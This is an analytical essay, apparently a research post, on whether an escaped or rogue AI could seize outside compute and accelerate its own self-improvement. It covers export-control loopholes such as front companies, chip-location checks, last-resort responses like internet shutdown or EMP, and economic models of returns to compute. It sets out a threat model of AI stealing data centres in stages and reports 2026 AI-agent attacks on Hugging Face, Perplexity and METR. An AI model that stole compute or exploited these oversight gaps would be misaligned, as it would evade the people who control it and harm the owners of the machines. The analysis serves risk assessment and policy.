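A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. American export controls had long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the rental of the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, issued an opinion that they did not cover providing computing power through the cloud.

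The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

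Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, which would cost $45,000 a day to rent. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's machines among linked buildings.

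The nationality test is the main gap an AI could exploit. A front company based in an unrestricted country could rent more than 750 H100s without triggering the licence requirement. The rule is also aimed at overseas data centres, while most AI compute is in the United States. It could still help indirectly, because a data centre that must find out who controls a customer is more likely to notice that a company has no real owner, office or business.

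A separate rule from January 2026 allows companies to sell certain chips to China only if, among other conditions, the final recipient screens its users to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

Nvidia reportedly now requires smaller cloud companies to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays this from a report by The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is accurate, Nvidia could compare the large customers of many clouds, which might expose a buyer that had spread its orders among them. However, the lists would not show what the customers run, or include a thief who uses a real customer's account.

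### Checking where chips are

Congress is also considering a requirement that exported chips make it possible to tell whether somebody has moved them. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, is one of three chip-security bills that may become part of the annual defence bill. The requirement was not yet law in early December, and negotiators expected to release the defence bill's final text that month.

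Under the act, an inspector could visit the data centre, the company could attest to the chips' location, or each chip could answer a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the answer limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

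Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the committee's version. That version calls for "periodic" inspections, but random ones would be safer because an owner who expects a visit can move chips beforehand. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require any mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, pointed out that the department would choose among the kinds of check, so it could require only inspections and never require chips to answer a signal.

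Location checks on chips would catch smugglers but rarely an AI, because an AI that rents a server or breaks into one leaves the chips where they are, and the checks would still show the correct location. The checks would be more useful once somebody had recognised the danger. Authorities that knew where large groups of chips were could ask the owners to inspect them or switch them off, and would have a better idea of which machines were unaccounted for.

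### Last resorts

If ordinary measures failed and an AI threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure that all computers depend on. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways to respond to a rogue AI spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear explosions high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse, and using AI designed to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that one country could, in principle, carry out quickly by itself.

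Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a summary of the findings, reports that no option for cutting off the AI was reliable and that each could do enormous harm. The internet consists of many separately run networks with a great deal of spare capacity between them. A government could try to interfere with the protocols these networks use to exchange traffic, but 112.ua reports that the number of cables and alternative routes could make a complete disconnection practically impossible. A nearly complete disconnection would be economically devastating, since payments, deliveries and much of modern communication depend on the internet.

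Disconnection would also leave the computers running. An AI inside a large data centre with its own power supply would lose contact with copies elsewhere and with anyone who paid it, but it could keep training a successor on the machines it had. Disconnection would disrupt the AI most if it depended on many small sites, which are also the hardest to find one by one.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could damage the AI's computers. When the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, the pulse put out street lights in Hawaii. A single explosion affects only part of the Earth, so an attack on an AI with machines on several continents would require many. The explosions would also damage power grids, hospitals and communications, and another nuclear power might mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate.

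Using specialised AI against the rogue AI would do less physical damage. One version, a "hunter-killer", would search for the rogue and destroy it. It would need access to every machine the rogue had occupied, including those whose owners didn't know it was there, and it would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue. A system with those abilities could itself get out of control. Developers would also have to build and test it in advance, because a takeoff lasting a few weeks would leave little time to do so once it began.

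Vermeer's options have poor prospects, but they are meant for a worldwide emergency, and a smaller outbreak might still be stopped. A cloud company can switch off a rented server in seconds, and a software maker can close a shared flaw on every machine that installs its update. But BRICKSTORM routinely survived both restarts and standard attempts to remove it, and Kutscher estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker releases a fix. A week's delay would make little difference if the AI gained a few servers a month, but at anything like the pace of Palisade's simulation, it would reach every vulnerable machine it could find within the first day.

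## How much would extra hardware speed up self-improvement, and would the gain be sudden?

Suppose an acquisition multiplies an AI's compute by *M*. A simple assumption is that the speed of self-improvement rises by some power of *M*:

speed-up = *M*^*a*

The exponent *a* measures the returns to compute. If *a* is 1, ten times the hardware brings ten times the speed, and if *a* is 0, extra hardware adds no speed. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times the compute would bring 10 times the speed, which implies that *a* is 0.25. The table applies that value and two higher ones to some of the acquisitions considered so far.

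| Acquisition | *M* | Speed-up if *a* = 0.25 | If *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with a tenth of the world's AI compute obtains 1% of the rest | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| The same developer obtains all of it | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| A developer gives a restricted AI the whole fleet | 700 | 5 | 26 | 700 |
| Yudkowsky's example | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| An escaped copy obtains 1% of the world's AI compute | 67,000 | 16 | 260 | 67,000 |

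By Yudkowsky's own figure, an AI that already had a tenth of the world's AI compute and took over the rest would need 28 years for changes that would otherwise take 50. Taking 1% of the rest would make it about 2% faster. The escaped copy in the last row gains far more, but it starts with two or three H100s, on which self-improvement would be extremely slow.

### What determines the returns

Much of the extra hardware would go to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released product.

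Cunningham and colleagues also use a rule from economics that gives a rough value for *a*. A company that wants the most research for its money divides its spending so that an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company has 1% more of that input. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to another estimate they cite. If the other two-thirds went on compute, 1% more compute would add about 0.67% to research effort.

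Some of that effort would be wasted because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If 1% more effort speeds up progress by only 0.7%, which is a guess, *a* is 0.47. This estimate is close to the square root in the table, but it holds only for small changes to a company's current mix of staff and chips.

Extra hardware can also run more copies of the AI, but more copies may not make up for a lack of ability. The usual models add up researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A bigger model might avoid this problem, but the AI would have to train it first.

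Some work also has to happen in order. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of Intel, which could have afforded many more researchers. It did not hire twice as many to produce new chips twice as fast, because its engineers needed the results of one generation before they could design the next. An AI that has to wait for a training run or a long experiment faces the same constraint.

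Suppose that a fifth of a project's time is spent on steps that no amount of hardware can shorten, and that the rest speeds up in proportion to the hardware. Ten times the hardware makes the project 3.6 times as fast, which corresponds to *a* = 0.55. With 10,000 times the hardware, the project is just under five times as fast, and *a* falls to 0.17. Returns measured on small increases in compute could therefore badly overstate the effect of a very large increase.

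### Could software improve fast enough without more hardware?

An AI that could improve explosively on its existing hardware would have little need for outside computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that this is plausible once AI can do all the work of AI research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces still better software. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more research.

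They summarise the balance in a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. On fixed hardware, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but the five doublings still make software about 30 times better in under a year.

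Historical estimates of *r* include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson settled on 1 to 4 for AI software. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, because researchers' supply of chips was growing during the period of past progress. In the lower range, progress could either speed up or slow down.

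Training time could also slow self-improvement, since a new model can take months to train. One reply is that the AI could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a run could take a third of the time and still produce a model equivalent to one trained with ten times the compute at the old efficiency. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

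Tadepalli separates two conditions that *r* combines. The compute needed to run AI has to fall quickly enough, and the share of research tasks that only people can do has to shrink quickly enough. Each condition has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do, but they are so uncertain that both exceeded 1 in only 49% of simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the process.

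Cunningham and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion about the present. They measure AI ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That works out at 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the productivity gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

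### Can research labour replace compute?

Sceptics object that even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection using a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, here thinking and compute. The parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, fixed compute sets a maximum speed of progress, however much thinking the AI does. With equal weight on both inputs, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times the original speed.

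Economists have estimated a ρ of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which would cap AI progress at roughly six times its present speed. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because they typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could multiply the labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making workers cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

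When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments of a given kind. This would help less if only experiments near the size of the leading models were informative, because those models keep growing. But Forethought argues that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a decade, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone would deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

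The most direct attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for compute produced two opposite results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected staff numbers, wages and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024. They used these data to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far the companies shifted from people to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If it is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, and if it is 0, labour can't replace compute at all.

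Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an estimate of 2.58. When they counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both results come from the same 27 observations. The data on research compute were especially weak, because they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. The estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests a far higher proportion in 2024. The results would not change if the true ratio were different but constant, though they could if it shifted over the decade.

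The people most doubtful about a software explosion have the most reason to worry about an AI suddenly acquiring outside compute. If compute is the bottleneck, an explosion on fixed hardware is less likely, but additional hardware is more valuable because nothing else can remove the limit. If labour can replace compute, the AI might accelerate without acquiring more compute.

Once AIs do all the research, Whitfill and Wu's basic equations give the same speed-up in both cases. An AI with ten times the hardware could run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many AI researchers, so research effort would rise tenfold. Only duplicated work keeps *a* below 1. If the AI also made its models take ten times as much computing power to train, it would lose much of this benefit, because it could run no more tests near full size than before.

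Extra hardware helps less if people still do part of the research. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can replace one another, an AI that could do half of them could raise research output to at most 5.9 times what people would achieve alone, even with unlimited compute. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370 times. An escaped AI would have no human colleagues to do the remaining tasks, so in this model it would make no progress until it could do every essential task itself, or persuade or pay people to help.

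### A head start or a lasting acceleration

If a project's compute is growing *g*-fold a year, multiplying it by *M* at once gives the project the compute it would otherwise have had ln *M* / ln *g* years later. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate a tenfold gain equals 1.9 years of growth. At the more recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, it equals 2.5 years, because slower growth would take longer to supply the same machines.

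| Compute multiplier | Growth brought forward at 3.3-fold a year | At 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 26 days | 34 days |
| 10 | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 700 | 5.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 10,000 | 7.7 years | 10 years |

These figures cover only hardware. A project that suddenly gained 10,000 times the compute would not gain the ideas, data and lessons from mistakes that would normally have accumulated over the ten years such growth takes.

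Acquiring compute can speed up progress without making it accelerate afterwards. For example, a project might have an *r* of 0.7 and need a month for its next doubling of software. If its compute grows tenfold and *a* is 0.5, that doubling takes about ten days instead. But each later doubling still takes 35% longer than the one before, as it would have without the extra hardware. After about two months and almost four doublings, the project is back to its old pace of one doubling a month. Without the acquisition it would have managed nearly two doublings in that time, so the extra hardware has put it about two doublings ahead.

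Repeated acquisitions could sustain the pace of self-improvement. Growing compute probably explains much of AI software's steady improvement, even though ideas become harder to find. But steady growth in compute does not by itself cause acceleration. If compute and software each double every month, their product quadruples every month, which is a fast but constant growth rate. For acquisition to drive an explosion, the growth rate would have to keep rising, and an AI that takes existing machines eventually runs out of them.

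### Testing the uranium pile

Yudkowsky compared a bonanza to extra uranium that makes a slow reaction self-sustaining. Let *S* be the quality of an AI's software, and *b* the percentage by which a 1% improvement in it raises the amount of improvement in the next period. Then, for some constant *c*:

rate of improvement = *c* × *M*^*a* × *S*^*b*

Dividing by *S* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* × *M*^*a* × *S*^(*b* − 1). This rate rises as the software improves only if *b* is greater than 1. More hardware multiplies the growth rate but does not change that condition. An AI with a *b* of 0.9 would speed up when it gained 10,000 times the compute and then slow down again. The conditions that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues derive for fixed compute also do not depend on how much compute there is.

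The pile argument therefore requires the extra hardware to raise *b* from below 1 to above 1, not just to provide a large bonanza. Yudkowsky suggested this might happen because better algorithms and more hardware each make the other more valuable. A million-dollar innovation that improves everything a company does by 1% is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but a good one for a $1 billion company. In the same way, an AI with more machines would find more improvements worth the effort. But a 1% improvement is still 1% on any number of machines, so this alone need not raise *b*. Yudkowsky saw very little way to quantify the chance that extra hardware would raise *b* above 1.

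A shortage of experiments could raise and lower *b* in the required way. If ρ is −0.2 and AI labour is 1,000 times as plentiful, relative to compute for experiments, as when the two were in balance, adding 1% more labour raises research effort by only 0.20%. If each 1% improvement in software also directly makes later improvements 0.75% faster, and we ignore duplicated work, *b* is 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95, and progress slows.

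If the AI gets ten times as much hardware for experiments, labour is only 100 times as plentiful relative to hardware. Adding 1% more labour then raises research effort by 0.285%, and *b* rises to 1.035. Because *b* is now above 1, progress accelerates. But better software supplies more labour and no more chips, so the old imbalance returns. Once the software is 2.4 times as good, *b* is back to 1 and the acceleration ends.

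Under these assumptions, the extra hardware causes an acceleration that would not otherwise happen only if the direct effect is between about 0.72 and 0.80, and only for a while. The acceleration could last if better software reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as it added labour. But *b* would then have been 1.75 from the beginning, and the AI would not have needed the extra hardware to accelerate.

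A larger model could have a more lasting effect if it could do research tasks that the old one couldn't. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to Epoch AI's index, nearly the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If each further point then raised research productivity by 15% instead of 9%, self-improvement could start to sustain itself. They expect the value of a point to keep rising, but nobody has shown that a tenfold increase in compute would be enough. This seems to be the best case for the pile argument, and it requires an AI already close to the threshold.

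A chain reaction of self-improvement would also be slow at first. In the first man-made nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the pile could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI just over the threshold would likewise depend on its slowest improvements, including those that need a new training run. It would take off within days only if the quick improvements were enough to sustain the process by themselves.

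### Is taking over computing centres all or nothing?

So far the acquisition has been treated as a single event. Compute would become part of the feedback loop if each theft made the next one easier. In a 2019 online discussion, one participant argued that this could make an AI's capabilities jump. In this scenario, the AI takes over somebody else's computing centre and expands into it, uses its increased ability to take over better-defended centres, and finally defends itself while it deals with the rest of the world.

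The participant thought that stealing compute would either succeed completely or fail. An AI with a poor chance of success would probably get caught and lose everything, so hardly any would try, and any that did would soon disappear. An AI with a good enough chance could gain an enormous amount of hardware in one series of thefts. A small improvement in skill would therefore separate an AI with almost no stolen compute from one with a great deal.

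An AI that becomes only slightly more reliable could go from probable failure to probable success. If it must take over 20 data centres in a row, and one failure ends the attempt, a 90% chance of success at each centre gives it a 12% chance overall. Raising the chance at each centre to 99% gives it an 82% chance overall.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one failure ends everything. If each owner clears only its own machines, the AI keeps spreading only if each site leads, on average, to more than one new site before its owner finds the AI. At Mandiant's overall rate of discovery, a site lasts about 21 days, so the AI would spread if it took over a new site from each existing one every 18 days, but would die out if that took 25 days.

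This is a real threshold, but crossing it doesn't have to cause a jump. With a new site every 18 days, the number of sites would take about three months to double. Growth would be sudden only if the AI's attack speed rose far above the threshold before defenders reacted, as in Palisade's simulation.

A common reply to claims that an AI could leap ahead by using idle hardware is that a slightly weaker AI would have used the same hardware a little earlier and gained a little less, so progress would come in a series of smaller steps. The participant who proposed the theft argument accepted this reply for hardware overhang in general, but thought theft was different because a weaker AI would fail to take the machines at all. Another participant doubted the reply even for hardware obtained lawfully, because if using it depends on one new idea, the first AI to have that idea would gain a great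 deal from hardware that was useless to earlier AIs.

The reply does partly apply to theft. Weaker AIs would break into the easiest machines first, and the machines' owners would then repair or replace them, leaving fewer easy targets for a later AI. But a failed theft leaves the chips in place for a more capable attacker, so weaker AIs reduce what a later AI could gain only if their attacks lead to better defences. Lawful use probably reduces it more. Developers already run their best models on much of the world's AI compute, so an AI that stole it would mostly be displacing other AIs.

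### Partial successes in 2026

There were many unsuccessful or limited attempts in 2026, including those against Hugging Face, Perplexity and METR, whereas the all-or-nothing argument implies that there would be very few until success became likely. In each case, defenders learned something while the attackers' gains were still tiny compared with the world's compute.

Results on a fixed target have risen much more steeply. In Palisade's experiment, the success rate of Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, with most of the gain in the last three. Real defences change as victims cancel stolen keys and software makers repair the flaws that attackers reveal. If they had stayed as weak as the ones in that test, this rise would look a lot like a threshold. But an AI's real-world success depends on how far it is ahead of current defences, so its chances could rise slowly even while its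 scores on an old test rise quickly. Its chances could also jump if a new model found flaws much faster than people could repair them.

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face and Perplexity kept going despite repeated failures, which limits what we can learn from these cases. An AI that understood the all-or-nothing argument might wait until it was confident of success, so defenders would have no failed attempts to warn them. They might still learn from less patient AIs of similar ability. That possibility makes a completely unexpected jump less likely, unless the cautious AI was well ahead of the others.

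A sudden gain in compute would also take time to make the AI more capable. The AI could run more copies of its current model within hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures implying that running ten times as many copies increases research output as much as replacing each copy with a model that scores 8 to 15 points higher on Epoch AI's index, although they consider the underlying estimates out of date. That would be a large increase in output, but training a better model could still take months, which would give the owners of the stolen machines time to notice.
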